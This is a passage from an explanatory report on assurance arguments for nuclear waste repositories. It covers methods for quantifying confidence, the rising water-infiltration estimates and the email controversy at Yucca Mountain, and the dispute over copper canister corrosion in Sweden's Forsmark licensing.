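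At one stage, the reasoning seems to have been that reasonable confidence in 1 in 10,000 made it safe to treat 1 in 1,000 as certain. Bishop and colleagues asked when such a step is valid. Let *y* be the claimed probability of failure on demand and *x* the doubt, meaning the probability that the true value is higher than *y*. The most pessimistic reading is that the system fails with probability *y* if the claim is true and fails every time if it is false. The overall probability of failure is then at most

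*y*(1 − *x*) + *x* = *x* + *y* − *xy*

This is the previous formula with harm assumed certain whenever the argument is flawed, so it needs no estimate of the chance of harm in that case. But to conclude 0.001 from a claim of 0.0001, the expert must be at least 99.91 per cent confident in the claim, leaving a doubt of no more than 0.0009. Lowering *y* helps little, because the bound can never fall below *x*. In the example with a calculated risk of 1 in a million and a 1 in 1,000 chance of a flaw, the bound is just over 1 in 1,000, about ninety times the total obtained with a 1 in 100 chance of harm if the argument is flawed. Bishop and colleagues consider the result too conservative to be useful when it rests on prior belief alone.

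An expert who is 99 per cent confident that a system's failure probability is below 0.0005 can initially conclude only that it is below about 0.0105. Successful tests lower this bound quickly, because a system that failed every time would fail its first test. The bound is 0.00057 after 50 successful demands and 0.000504 after 1,000. It never falls below 0.0005 unless the expert also gives some probability to the system having no faults, which may be reasonable for very simple software.

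These results require tests that represent real use and a reliable way to recognise a failure. Neither is available for a repository, so its operator has to rely on judgement about *x*, and the evidence on overconfidence in such judgements is discouraging. *How to reason about Risk, given Inevitable Doubt* (Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini, 2024) cites the Boeing 737 MAX and Fukushima as examples of how wrong assessments made before operation can be.

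### Should anyone put a number on confidence?

Other researchers have tried to calculate confidence in a whole safety argument from confidence in its parts. Graydon and Holloway (2016), in *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments*, reviewed twelve such techniques for NASA. They made small changes to the proposers' examples and got implausible results from nine of the techniques. Of the other three, two had no worked example in their papers that Graydon and Holloway could reproduce, and the third had an example that was unsuitable for the purpose.

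In one case, the argument covered 21 hazards, and the technique gave the claim that all were under control a sufficiency score of 0.80 on a scale from 0 to 1. Graydon and Holloway then made the evidence on one hazard strongly unfavourable. The score fell only to 0.77, and the technique still rated the argument acceptable, although an engineer would want to investigate the bad result before going further. When they relabelled 19 of the other hazards as a single hazard, without changing the system or what anyone knew about it, the score dropped to 0.08. With another technique, cutting confidence in the completeness of the hazard list from 99.9 to 0.1 per cent lowered confidence in safety only from 90 to 86 per cent.

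They also found no trustworthy source for the numbers that analysts must enter, and little evidence that the outputs were accurate. The best evidence was an experiment with 31 master's students and a survey of 21 safety experts. They do not dispute the underlying probability theory, but they worry that people will trust a precise-looking number more than a verbal judgement based on equally little evidence. The twelve techniques did not include the bound from Bishop and colleagues. Its algebra is sound, but the objection about inputs also applies to *x*.

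Bloomfield and Rushby (2025), in *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments*, reply with a new method that they say avoids the counterexamples. Bloomfield also co-authored the conservative bound. Assessors first check the logic of the argument and look for defeaters, which are reasons why a claim might be false or its evidence inadequate. They calculate confidence only after answering every defeater or showing that those remaining pose negligible risk. Under that rule, strongly unfavourable evidence about one hazard should stop the assessment before favourable scores can hide it.

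Bloomfield and Rushby also withdraw two of their earlier methods from general use. One multiplied the confidence in each supporting claim, and the other added up the doubts. With 21 claims at 99 per cent, these methods give an overall confidence of 81 and 79 per cent, and both figures fall as more claims are added, even if some claims support the same point in different ways. The new method uses different formulas depending on whether the claims cover separate circumstances or support each other.

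This answers the objection about masking better than the objection about inputs. Bloomfield and Rushby stress that the confidence figures are subjective judgements, preferably reached by consensus, but a group can be overconfident too. They defend numbers mainly as a way to compare arguments and decide where more evidence is worth gathering, which requires less accuracy than a licensing decision. For licensing decisions, Graydon and Holloway had proposed three tests: whether different assessors reach similar figures for the same argument, whether different acceptable arguments for the same system produce similar figures, and whether systems with higher figures have fewer accidents. The last test would be the most informative but also the hardest to carry out, because accidents are rare and most safety arguments are confidential.

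## What happened when the water estimate at Yucca Mountain rose?

Yucca Mountain is a desert ridge in Nevada where the United States planned to bury its spent nuclear fuel and other high-level waste. The Department of Energy was to build and run the repository under a licence from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. The tunnels would lie in volcanic tuff more than 200 metres above the water table, and much of the case for the site rested on how little water seemed to reach them. In 1995 the department used two alternative ranges for the water entering the mountain, one built around 0.02 millimetres a year and the other around 1.25. In 1998 it raised the estimate to 7.7 millimetres a year, nearly 400 times the lower rate and six times the higher one, but it still applied for a licence ten years later.

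### Infiltration, percolation and seepage

Infiltration is the water that sinks below the reach of evaporation and plant roots. Percolation is the flow through the rock at the depth of the tunnels, and seepage is the water that drips into a tunnel. Percolation can be smaller than infiltration because sloping rock layers divert some of the water sideways. Seepage is usually much smaller than percolation because capillary forces hold water in the rock, where it flows around the tunnel.

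*Unsaturated flow modeling in performance assessments for the Yucca Mountain disposal system* (Rechard, Birkholzer and colleagues, 2014) gives the fullest history of these estimates. Its account is frank, though several of its authors worked on the project. The table combines the paper's figures with those of later reviews.

| Assessment | Present climate (mm a year) | Wetter climates (mm a year) | Quantity |
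|---|---|---|---|
| Environmental assessment, mid-1980s | 0.1 and 0.5 | 5 and 20 | Percolation |
| 1991 | Mean of 1, for all climates | Same distribution | Percolation |
| 1993 | Mean of 0.5 | Mean of 10 | Infiltration |
| 1995 | 0.01–0.05 or 0.5–2 | Present value times a random factor | Infiltration |
| 1998 | 7.7 | 42 and 110 | Infiltration |
| 2000 | 3.6 (4.1 above the tunnels) | 8.6 and 13.4 | Infiltration |
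| 2007, replacement model | 14.3 | 25.5 and 30.0 | Infiltration |

Higher estimates existed from the start. According to the Office of Civilian Radioactive Waste Management's *Evaluation of Technical Impact on the Yucca Mountain Project Technical Basis* (2006), geologists in 1983 assumed that up to 3 per cent of the rain, or 6 millimetres a year, entered the ground. A U.S. Geological Survey report of 1984 gave a range of 0.5 to 4.5 millimetres a year. The release calculations for the environmental assessment used 0.5 millimetres a year as the upper value for the present climate.

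In 1991 the analysts had a mean but no measure of its uncertainty, so they chose an exponential distribution, a standard choice when only the mean is known. They thought it was wide enough to cover both the present climate and wetter ones over the next 10,000 years. In the 1998 model, percolation under the present climate alone averaged about 5.5 millimetres a year across the modelled area. Under the 1991 distribution, the chance of a value that high was about 1 in 240.

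### Why the estimate rose

The early figures depended on a theory of how water moves through tuff. The solid rock between the fractures, called the matrix, has fine pores and conducts very little water. According to this theory, water stays in the matrix until the pores are almost full and only then enters the fractures. Measurements showed that the pores were 50 to 70 per cent full, so the analysts inferred that little water was passing through. Sandia National Laboratories calculated that 0.5 millimetres a year was the most that could fit the data.

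If water runs down fractures without soaking into the rock matrix beside them, half-full pores are almost no evidence of how much water is flowing. By 1991 the analysts had enough indirect evidence of fracture flow to run a second model, in which water moved only through fractures. But they kept the older model, and in 1993 they added a rule to it that limited the effect of high infiltration. Whenever infiltration exceeded what the matrix could conduct, the rule reset percolation to that amount in half the runs and to a random value around it in the rest. As a result, water flowed through fractures in only 18 per cent of the runs for a dry climate.

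The analysts changed the model as well as the water estimate. The 1998 assessment was the first to calculate flow in fractures and matrix separately, in three dimensions, from the surface to the water table. Using later versions of that model, James Houseworth of Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory found that pore saturation hardly changed when infiltration rose from 3.9 to 17.6 millimetres a year. Saturation measurements, which had once seemed to cap the estimate at 0.5, therefore no longer constrained it.

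Field data also supported a higher estimate. Alan Flint, a hydrologist at the Geological Survey, described the data in *Panel on Postclosure Performance* (2007), a meeting transcript from the U.S. Nuclear Waste Technical Review Board, which Congress created in 1987 to review the department's science. Flint said that in the 1980s everyone expected water to enter through the stream channels, so the instruments went there. His team tracked moisture in 99 shallow boreholes with neutron probes and found that much of the water entered on ridges and slopes, where the soil is thin.

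One borehole record shows how easily the team could have missed this. For about ten years, winter rain wet the upper ground and plants drew the water out again. Then floods in 1995 drove water deep into the tuff. The team later realised they had drilled the hole a week after a similar flood in 1984, which explained some early deep moisture that had puzzled them. If they had logged the hole only during the ten years between the floods, they would have seen almost no deep infiltration. At another hole, a single event added about 300 millimetres of water, and the rock drained at about 23 millimetres a year between events.

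The 1995 estimate came before the full analysis of these records. Its higher range started from the average of the preliminary rates observed in the area, but the analysts left out one rate of 13.4 millimetres a year. Including it would have raised the average by an amount that depends on the number of sites.

The evidence from chlorine-36 was more contentious. Nuclear tests in the 1950s and 1960s added this radioactive isotope to rain, so water with a high concentration of it must have fallen since then. Flint reported that the isotope had passed through a layer of porous tuff that was supposed to hold water back in one borehole that crossed faults, but had stopped in that layer in a nearby hole without faults. Chemists at Los Alamos National Laboratory also reported the isotope in samples from an exploratory tunnel near repository depth, which would mean that some water had travelled hundreds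 of metres in about fifty years. A later study by the Geological Survey and Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory did not find the signal in its own samples, and the two sides never settled the disagreement. If the Los Alamos result is right, it shows that fast paths exist but doesn't show how much water they carry.

In 1997 the department asked seven outside experts for estimates. Five of them gave average infiltration rates between 3.9 and 11.3 millimetres a year, with a combined mean of 8.7. The other two estimated percolation from data deeper in the mountain and got 7.4 and 21.1. The panel clearly supported a figure well above those of 1995. But it was less independent than it looks, because one of the Survey hydrologists whose emails later caused trouble had briefed it on the data and the model. One panel member built his own infiltration model as a check and got similar results, though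 he used the project's weather data.

For 1998 the analysts also prepared maps with three times the base infiltration and a third of it. Three was the largest factor that still fitted the temperatures measured in the mountain, and they chose a third for symmetry. They gave the base map a weight of 0.6. Rechard and colleagues give the low and high maps weights of 0.1 and 0.3 in one passage, but 0.3 and 0.1 in another. The mean stays at 7.7 if the low map had the larger weight, but rises to 11.8 if the high map did. Two years later, after the Survey had improved its treatment of evaporation and surface runoff, the estimate above the tunnels fell to 4.1, still at least twice the top of the 1995 range.

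### How the safety case absorbed the rise

Nobody can say how much of the safety margin the extra water used up, because the project changed its measure of safety during the same years and no single limit applied throughout. The environmental assessment used the total radioactivity crossing a boundary 10 kilometres away in 10,000 years, and in 1991 the boundary was 5 kilometres away. Analysts added a dose from drinking water in 1993. By 2000 they were calculating the dose to people 20 kilometres from the repository.

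Doses calculated after the estimate rose are easier to compare. The department's 1998 viability assessment used the higher water estimate and gave a peak dose of about 3 millisieverts a year, roughly the natural background, about 300,000 years in the future. At the time, no dose limit applied that far ahead. The 2008 licence application gave peak mean doses of about 0.0024 millisieverts a year in the first 10,000 years and 0.02 in the first million. The limits for those periods were by then 0.15 and 1 millisievert a year, about 60 and 50 times the calculated doses. The peak calculated in 1998 would have been three times the later million-year limit.

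Most of the fall in dose from 3 to 0.02 must have come from changes other than less water, chiefly in the engineered barriers and the way analysts modelled them. The 1998 calculation used infiltration of 42 millimetres a year for the climate that prevailed over most of the million years. The 2008 application used a range with a mean of about 32 for the period after 10,000 years. That reduction of about a quarter is too small to explain a fall in dose by a factor of about 150.

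Between the two assessments, the department came to rely more on another barrier and also changed the design substantially. In the 1998 design, each container had a thick outer wall of ordinary steel and a thinner inner wall of Alloy 22, a nickel alloy that corrodes very slowly. The next design put the Alloy 22 on the outside, with stainless steel inside for strength. It also added drip shields, which are titanium covers that stand over the containers and deflect water and falling rock.

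Rechard and colleagues report that the share of containers under drips was the most important source of uncertainty in the dose in 1998 but no longer mattered much in 2000. This was partly because the analysts now assumed that containers corrode in damp air as they do under drips, and partly because water did not flow through a container until corrosion was far advanced. Uncertainty about infiltration and the rock's hydraulic properties still affected the dose in 2000. But the metal had to fail before water could carry much waste away, so the safety case now depended heavily on corrosion rates that nobody had observed for more than a few decades.

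A new model of seepage also helped. The environmental assessment had assumed that water entered the tunnels in proportion to the rock that miners removed, up to a quarter of all percolation. The 1998 assessment was the first to model capillary diversion, which keeps most of the water out. The physics is well established, and for the 2000 assessment analysts calibrated the model against tests that released water above a small chamber in the rock. Still, analysts added this barrier to the calculation in the same assessment as the higher infiltration.

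### Did the water estimate drive the new design?

The move to stronger containers began before the department found more water than expected. The documents therefore support only part of the common account, in which the department covered the waste with metal to compensate for the extra water. The assessments of the 1980s and 1991 assumed thin-walled containers, but in 1993 one option had 100 millimetres of steel around 9.5 millimetres of a nickel alloy. The 1995 assessment assumed large, thick-walled containers with several layers, when the highest present-day infiltration under consideration was 2 millimetres a year.

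Rechard and colleagues explain that designers set the tunnels 81 metres apart so that the middle of the rock between them would stay below boiling point and let water drain past. The spacing addressed the way the waste's heat would redistribute water, and it would have been sensible at the old infiltration rates too.

The project may have considered a more direct response. In an October 1998 email with the subject line "Design Features 23/24", which the Office of Civilian Radioactive Waste Management reprinted, a Survey employee described a task for the project's engineers that involved levelling the top of the mountain. Infiltration depends strongly on slope and soil depth, so the engineers were apparently considering whether they could reduce it at the surface.

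The higher water estimate seems to have strengthened the case for drip shields. They entered the design soon after an assessment in which dripping water was the largest uncertainty, and their main purpose is to keep drips off the containers. But they also protect against rockfall and provide a second metal barrier if the alloy corrodes faster than expected, so the estimate may not have been the only reason for adding them.

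### The emails

In November 2004, contractors were sorting archived emails for a database that the licensing rules required. They found messages in which Survey employees who worked on infiltration mocked the project's quality assurance rules, which made scientists document where every number came from. "Wait till they figure out that nothing I've provided them is QA," one wrote in 1998. Another message described an error in air temperatures that had made the simulated future climates too cool. The writer felt tempted to tell the users but was "continuing to keep mum." Cooler air evaporates less water, so the error probably raised the infiltration estimate, but the users could not have known that.

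The people who wrote the emails had also developed the model behind the nine infiltration maps in the 2000 assessment. The inspectors general of two departments investigated, and nobody faced criminal charges. The Department of Energy also had to establish whether the maps were sound, and in February 2006 its Office of Civilian Radioactive Waste Management concluded that they were, because other scientists' data agreed with them. Average infiltration on the maps was between 1 and 6 per cent of precipitation, which the Office compared with groundwater studies from Nevada, the Columbia Plateau in Washington state and the Southwest.

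This comparison was too loose to settle much, because it could not distinguish between two widely different estimates. In the Nevada basins, between 3 and 10 per cent of precipitation typically reached the groundwater. The Survey's central estimate for the present climate was 1.9 per cent, below that range, and the replacement model that Sandia was then developing would give about 8 per cent, within it.

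Estimates from Yucca Mountain itself also tended to be higher than the Survey's central 3.6 millimetres a year. The Office cites 7 to 14 from the chloride balance, 8.2 from the age of trapped groundwater and an average of 5.9 from calcite deposits. These figures confirm the Survey's order of magnitude but not its central value.

### A replacement with about three times the water

The department had ordered the replacement model from Sandia in October 2005, before completing its own review. The U.S. Nuclear Waste Technical Review Board's *Technical Evaluation of U.S. Department of Energy Yucca Mountain Infiltration Estimates* (2007) gives Sandia's estimate for the present climate as 14.3 millimetres a year, against the Survey's 3.6. The Board describes Sandia's estimate as about three times higher, although it is about four times the Survey's figure.

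The code did not cause the higher estimate. Scientists ran both models on one watershed for a test year and swapped their inputs, with the following results in millimetres.

| Soil and rock properties | Sandia model | Survey model, plants draw water from bedrock | Survey model, they do not |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sandia's | 37 | 23 | 42 |
| The Survey's | 14 | 8 | 12 |

When both models use the same properties and leave out plants' uptake of water from shallow bedrock, their results differ by less than 20 per cent. Using Sandia's properties raises the result by a factor of 2.6 to 3.5, and leaving out the uptake raises it by a factor of 1.5 to 1.8. Together, these two choices account for nearly all of the difference, at least in this watershed.

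Both choices had weak support at the site. Sandia did not use all the Survey's measurements of soil depth and of soil and rock properties, because quality reviewers could not trace some of them to approved records. For the most common soil, it inferred properties from similar soils at Hanford in Washington state, which gave about a tenth of the Survey's conductivity and half its water content. It also allowed for open fractures in the bedrock, which raised the average conductivity of one rock unit a thousandfold. It did not account for plants drawing water from the bedrock, although field studies had found roots in the cracks.

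In one case, reviewers rejected a rare set of measurements of water entering the mountain, partly because they were not allowed to speak to the scientists who had made them. The Board thought excluding such data had weakened the new analysis. It recommended that the department requalify the Survey's data, calibrate the new model to them and add the missing plant uptake. It also credited Sandia with treating uncertainty more completely, and found no significant error in either team's computational approach.

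### The weighting toward low values

Sandia's higher figures conflicted with measurements inside the mountain. Higher infiltration should cool the rock and dilute the chloride that evaporation leaves near the surface. Houseworth tested four of Sandia's maps, with average infiltration of 4.0, 10.1, 14.5 and 33.8 millimetres a year, and the driest map generally fitted the measurements best.

The temperature evidence was more limited than this suggests. The three drier maps gave nearly the same temperatures in two of the four boreholes, so only the other two boreholes were useful for distinguishing between those maps. The chloride data were more informative. The wetter maps underestimated chloride by about a factor of ten, while the driest map closely matched the measurements in one tunnel and gave slightly high values in another.

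The department kept all four maps but changed how often the safety calculation would use them. Sandia's probabilities implied weights of 0.2, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.3, from the driest map to the wettest. A statistical procedure called GLUE multiplied these by scores for how well each map fitted the temperature and chloride data. Rechard and colleagues give the final weights as 0.62, 0.16, 0.16 and 0.06. The new weights lower mean infiltration from about 17 millimetres a year to about 8 when applied to the averages Houseworth presented.

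Houseworth defended the procedure as a way to make the infiltration model consistent with underground observations. The principle is sound, since models that fit the evidence should get more weight, but the Board declined to endorse the result. It objected that the department had treated the choice of scoring formula as arbitrary, when recent research showed that the formula must reflect how errors in the model and data are distributed. The Board also knew of no other input in the safety assessment that analysts had reweighted to get the desired results from a later step.

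Its strongest objection was that the department applied the same weights to wetter future climates, although the temperature and chloride data reflect present and past conditions. In the department's forecast, the wettest of these climates begins after 2,000 years and lasts for the rest of the first 10,000, so the least justified use of the weights covered four-fifths of that period. A map can overestimate infiltration today because of a faulty soil property, and the same fault may matter more or less when rainfall is 60 per cent higher.

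The Board considered the Survey's lower estimates better supported and wanted the department to correct the inputs that had made Sandia's too high. The weighting lowered the estimate, as the evidence supported, but left those inputs uncorrected.

Rechard and colleagues report that the project later showed the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, in a sensitivity analysis, that changing the disputed weightings made no noticeable difference to the calculated dose. This result is a much better defence than the weighting itself, but it depends on the containers and drip shields performing as modelled.

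### A percolation range fixed by regulation

The regulator prescribed the range of percolation rates for the years after 10,000, which removed the question from dispute. In 2004 a federal court struck down the rule that had limited the assessment to 10,000 years, and the government extended the period to a million. In 2005 the Commission proposed that the department use a constant average percolation rate for the added time, drawn at random from between 13 and 64 millimetres a year. These limits correspond to 5 per cent of the lowest and 20 per cent of the highest rainfall expected. The final rule of March 2009 widened the range to between 10 and 100 millimetres and changed the shape of the distribution. According to Rechard and colleagues, these revisions changed the results only subtly.

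A fixed range is attractive because nobody can measure the rainfall of the next million years. Its original lower end was above every present-day estimate in the table except Sandia's, so it was not lenient. But it used a convention to set an input that governs 99 per cent of the assessment period. Parties to a licensing hearing normally cannot challenge the Commission's regulations, so they could not have used new evidence about the mountain to contest the range unless the rule changed.

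### Nevada's objections and the unfinished licence

Nevada opposed the repository throughout, and its concerns included the infiltration estimates. After the department applied in 2008, the state filed more than 200 formal objections. One of the most serious was about the drip shields, which the department planned to install only when it closed the repository, about a century after the first waste arrived. Nevada argued that the safety case could not rely on equipment that a later government might decide not to buy, or might be unable to place in hot, radioactive tunnels where rock could have fallen. The objection applies whichever infiltration estimate is right, but a higher estimate makes the shields more important.

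The objections never received a full hearing. The Obama administration tried to withdraw the application in 2010, and the Commission's licensing board suspended the case in 2011 as the money ran out. In 2013 a federal court ordered the Commission to continue with the funds it had left. Its technical staff then completed the safety evaluation, concluding in October 2014 that the repository would meet the requirements for the period after closure, subject to conditions. They reached that conclusion before Nevada's experts could contest it under cross-examination.

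In January 2015 the staff advised against authorising construction because the department had not secured the necessary land and water rights. As of 2025 the hearing had not resumed, and the department had no licence to build the repository.

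## How was Sweden's repository case defended when copper corrosion was disputed?

At Yucca Mountain, the Department of Energy accepted a higher water estimate and came to rely more on other barriers. In Sweden, SKB, the operator planning the Forsmark repository, instead contested the data behind researchers' claim that copper corrodes in pure water. It also made a bounding argument that its copper canisters would last even if the claim were true.

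The Land and Environment Court (2018) examined SKB's plan under Sweden's Environmental Code. As the court described it, SKB would pack canisters of waste in bentonite clay and bury them in the granite. Each canister holds about two tonnes of waste and has a cast-iron insert inside a copper shell 50 millimetres thick.

According to standard thermodynamic data, copper hardly reacts with water that contains no dissolved oxygen, so SKB treats sulphide as the main threat once the air trapped in the tunnels is gone. If copper also reacted with the water itself, the supply of the corroding substance would be practically unlimited.

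### The claim about oxygen-free water

The disputed reaction turns copper and water into a copper compound and hydrogen gas. According to standard data, it stops when the hydrogen around the metal reaches a pressure of about a millionth of a millibar. Hultquist reported in 1986 that copper in pure water gave off more hydrogen than this limit would allow, and other chemists challenged the result. Hultquist, Szakálos and colleagues renewed the claim in 2007.

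Hedin, Johansson and colleagues (2019), in *Supplementary information on canister integrity issues*, give SKB's account of the experiments. The researchers placed copper in water in a lower chamber. A palladium foil, which lets hydrogen through but no other gas, separated this chamber from an evacuated upper one. The hydrogen pressure in the upper chamber rose to as much as 1 millibar, about a million times the predicted value, and stayed there. Szakálos and colleagues suggested that copper, oxygen and hydrogen form a compound that chemists had not yet identified.

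Hedin and colleagues note that the hydrogen could also have come from the chambers' stainless steel, which releases it at a comparable rate. A run without copper would show how much comes from the steel. The critics reported such a run only in 2007, and leftover oxygen had probably consumed some of that run's hydrogen. The steady pressure may also have been a balance between hydrogen from the steel and hydrogen escaping through the foil, in which case it would not be evidence about copper.

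Hultquist and colleagues also kept copper in flasks of water for 15 years. The copper corroded in a flask sealed with palladium foil but not in one with a glass stopper. This fitted their theory, because only the foil would let hydrogen out and allow the reaction to continue. But when another researcher, Ollila, stored such flasks in an inert gas instead of air, the copper looked unchanged after almost seven years. A palladium-sealed flask that she left in air showed corrosion, so air had probably leaked past the foil in the original experiment.

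### Attempts to repeat the result

SKB paid for two large series of tests. Chemists at Uppsala University rebuilt the two-chamber apparatus with cleaner copper, purer water and careful background measurements, and detected no hydrogen from corrosion. They also looked for oxidised copper, which would be more direct evidence of corrosion. After up to 29 months they found less than a single layer of atoms, whereas the hydrogen the critics reported implied tens of layers. In 2018, Szakálos and colleagues objected to how the Uppsala group had controlled the gases and prepared the copper surfaces, and the group rejected each objection.

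Micans, a laboratory in Gothenburg, sealed copper in test tubes of oxygen-free water at 70°C for up to three years. Most samples gave off no hydrogen above the background, but the phosphorus-doped copper that SKB intends to use for the canisters did. If that hydrogen had come from corrosion, the copper would lose about 4.5 millimetres in a million years at that rate.

But the same copper gave off hydrogen at a similar rate without any water, and it stopped after the chemists heated it in a vacuum to drive out the gas already in the metal. The copper's hydrogen content, about half a part per million by weight, also fits the explanation that the gas came from the metal, because it could sustain the measured rate for roughly seven years.

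Some tests by other groups did find hydrogen. Becker and Hermansson detected it only when copper was present. However, about 1 millibar of oxygen remained in their apparatus, which could have hidden hydrogen produced by the steel in the run without copper. Senior and colleagues found no hydrogen at 50°C. At 75°C they measured an amount that would correspond to copper corrosion of 1 nanometre a year, but they had not ruled out other sources of the hydrogen.

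Together, these results make it very unlikely that the effect is as large as the critics reported. They are less conclusive about an effect of a nanometre a year or less, which is close to the instruments' detection limit.

### Would the canisters last anyway?

For the bounding argument, SKB assumed that all the hydrogen in the critics' experiments came from corrosion. It converted the measured rate of hydrogen production into a rate of copper loss and allowed for the higher temperatures of the first few thousand years. The calculated loss was about 1 millimetre in a million years. It was even smaller when SKB instead assumed that hydrogen around the canister stays at the pressure the critics reported and can escape only through the clay.

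Losing 1 millimetre would leave 98 per cent of the wall. Slightly less sulphide would then be needed to penetrate it, so some canisters might fail a little earlier.

The critics put the corrosion rate much higher. In 2015, Hultquist and colleagues claimed that their hydrogen measurements indicated a rate of 10 to 100 nanometres a year at room temperature. The table shows how much depends on this disagreement.

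| Constant corrosion rate (nanometres a year) | Copper lost in a million years | Effect on a 50-millimetre wall |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 mm | 2% gone |
| 10 | 10 mm | 20% gone |
| 50 | 50 mm | Gone after a million years |
| 100 | Whole wall | Gone after 500,000 years |

Hedin and colleagues reply that the critics' own data do not support the higher range. Unlike most of the dispute, this point could be checked by an outsider, because it depends on arithmetic and calibration. If SKB is right on this point, the margin is a factor of about 50. At the top of the critics' range, the copper wall would last only half the assessment period.

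The bound also assumes that the corrosion is fairly even and that hydrogen leaving the copper accounts for all of it. SKB argues that nothing in the experiments kept the hydrogen from escaping, so the reaction could hardly go faster underground. That is a good argument for corrosion at the surface, but it does not cover a reaction inside the metal whose products stay there, such as the one Szakálos later claimed to have found. The bound also does not account for pits or cracks, which can penetrate a wall while removing very little metal.

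SKB did not want to rely on this calculation alone. Hedin and colleagues write that even a harmless reaction of this kind would reveal an unsatisfactory lack of basic understanding of how copper corrodes in water. This is a sensible limit on a bounding argument, because analysts who misunderstand the chemistry may also choose the wrong worst case.

### Two opinions on the same day

The Swedish Radiation Safety Authority (SSM) and the court gave the government their opinions on 23 January 2018. SSM had reviewed the application under the Nuclear Activities Act, and the court had reviewed it under the Environmental Code. The government had the final say under both laws.

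The regulator, SSM, recommended approval in its *Pronouncement on licence applications for permission to develop facilities for final management* (2018), finding that the design "has the potential" to meet the safety requirements. It proposed that SKB should have to get its approval of a fuller safety report before construction, before trial operation and before routine operation. These approvals would be in addition to the review that Swedish law already requires at least every ten years.

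The court accepted the site, the clay, the rock and the environmental impact assessment. However, it held that the repository was permissible only if SKB produced evidence of long-term safety despite uncertainty about five processes that might damage the canister:

- corrosion by oxygen-free water
- pitting, in which sulphide eats small holes into the copper
- stress corrosion cracking, in which sulphide and tension in the metal together cause cracks
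- hydrogen embrittlement, in which hydrogen enters the copper and weakens it
- the effect of radiation on pitting, cracking and embrittlement

The court also wanted to know how the "sauna effect" might influence pitting and cracking. Water seeping towards a hot canister may evaporate and leave its salt behind, which could make the corrosion worse. Separately, the court asked the government to settle who would be responsible for the repository in the long term.

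SKB's managing director, Eva Halldén, conceded in SKB's *The Land and Environment Court's statement in the environmental licensing process* that the company had not fully answered the court's questions about the canister, but she was certain that the government would approve the repository once SKB had submitted the further documents. The Swedish NGO Office for Nuclear Waste Review (MKG), an opponent of the repository, went further than the court had, writing in its *Translation into English of the Swedish Environmental Court's opinion* that the court had said no.

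### How the burden of proof produced different answers

The two authorities disagreed less about copper than their conclusions suggest. SSM had also found that SKB's analysis was rather thin on some of these processes. SKB had often given reasons for excluding a process instead of calculating what would happen if it occurred. SSM wanted more of these calculations but was content to receive them later, because it would have further chances to refuse approval.

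The court ruled that SKB had to meet the requirements by the time of the decision on permissibility and could not rely on research planned for afterwards. It placed a heavy but not unreasonable burden of proof on SKB. It did not require a full investigation of leaks for the period beyond 100,000 years.

If both authorities had thought it 90 per cent likely that further tests would clear the canister, SSM could still have recommended a licence, because it could stop the project later if they did not. The court could just as consistently have withheld its approval, because it had to judge the evidence then available. SSM's approach depends on its willingness to refuse permission later, when SKB may already have dug the tunnels and refusal would be harder. The court's approach avoids this problem but may delay a safe design while SKB studies unlikely forms of damage.

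The court had a way to limit such delays. It compared the uncertainties raised by all the parties with those already in SKB's calculation, and ignored any additional ones that were minor. It also acknowledged that SKB's large margin left some room for more uncertainty, but judged the remaining doubts about the canister too serious. The summary of its opinion gives no estimate of how much of the margin these doubts might use up, so the reader cannot tell how close the decision was.

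The court and SSM had also seen different evidence. The court held hearings at which SKB's opponents testified, while SSM worked mainly from written material. SSM had examined technical reports on the disputed questions that SKB had not filed with its court application. Some of the court's doubts may therefore have arisen because it lacked these reports rather than because the science was incomplete.

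### SKB's answers and the outside reviews

SKB sent the government its answers in 2019, and SSM commissioned two groups of corrosion specialists to review them. One group was John Scully of the University of Virginia and Timothy Hicks of the British consultancy Galson Sciences. The other was Szakálos, who had helped make the original claim, and Christofer Leygraf of the Royal Institute of Technology in Stockholm. Both groups' reports appear in Scully, Hicks and colleagues (2019), *SSM's external experts' reviews of SKB's report on supplementary information on canister integrity issues*.

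| The court's question | Hedin and colleagues, for SKB | Scully and Hicks | Szakálos and Leygraf |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oxygen-free water | No sign of more corrosion than standard theory predicts | Question exhausted; sulphide matters more | Real, and may penetrate the wall within a few hundred years |
| Pitting | Excluded, but a shallower local attack is possible where clay has eroded | Pitting unlikely; shallow pits still poorly explained | Three test projects found pitting |
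| Stress corrosion cracking | Needs more sulphide than will reach the canister | Tests too short to rule out slow cracking | A cause of early canister failures |
| Hydrogen embrittlement | Too little hydrogen enters the copper | Usual form not a concern; slow cracking needs study | The main cause of early failures, which may affect up to 40% of canisters within 100–200 years |
| Radiation | Negligible | Dose rate too low to matter | SKB has not tested it under relevant conditions |

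Appointing Szakálos, a known opponent, made SSM less likely to overlook an objection, but it also meant that he was assessing a rebuttal of his own work. He and Leygraf concluded that SKB had answered none of the five questions satisfactorily. Citing theoretical calculations, they said that a hydroxide forms inside copper in oxygen-free groundwater. Hedin and colleagues cite other calculations, which yielded no stable compound able to drive continuing corrosion.

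The more persuasive criticism came from Scully and Hicks, who largely accepted SKB's position on oxygen-free water. Most of the cracking studies SKB relied on used a test that pulls a copper bar slowly until it breaks. The test may last less than 100 hours, so the bar can break before a slow crack has time to grow. A crack that took 100,000 years to cross a 50-millimetre wall would advance only about 6 nanometres in 100 hours. Scully and Hicks recommended long experiments on already cracked copper, with instruments sensitive enough to measure very slow growth.

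The sauna effect depended on how much water could escape as vapour. SKB calculated that salt would begin to matter if about 0.0001 litres a minute flowed into a canister's hole for 1,000 years and all of it escaped as vapour. It inferred from a 90-day test that less than 0.00006 litres a minute could escape. The critical rate is only 1.7 times this upper limit, but SKB expects much less to escape because vapour condenses in the cooler clay.

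Szakálos and Leygraf objected that the test supplied moist air instead of pressurised groundwater, which can crack the clay and let steam escape. They expected this to continue until the tunnels above had filled with water, which could take thousands of years. Scully and Hicks thought SKB's conclusion was reasonable but wanted a clearer explanation of why salt had collected near the heater in a Swiss field test.

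SKB changed its dose calculation in one respect, adding a local form of sulphide corrosion that it could not rule out in holes where groundwater had washed the clay away. The peak dose hardly changed, and the risk remained about a tenth of the limit.

The work on radiation also exposed an error in one of SKB's sub-models. Irradiated copper had formed hundreds of times more oxide in the laboratory than the model predicted. Researchers traced the difference to oxygen that forms when hydrogen peroxide breaks down on the copper surface. A corrected model predicted 54 nanometres of oxide for a case similar to one in which researchers had measured 62. For the canister, it gave a preliminary corrosion depth of about 0.85 micrometres (thousandths of a millimetre), well below the roughly 14 micrometres that SKB had cautiously assumed in its 2011 assessment.

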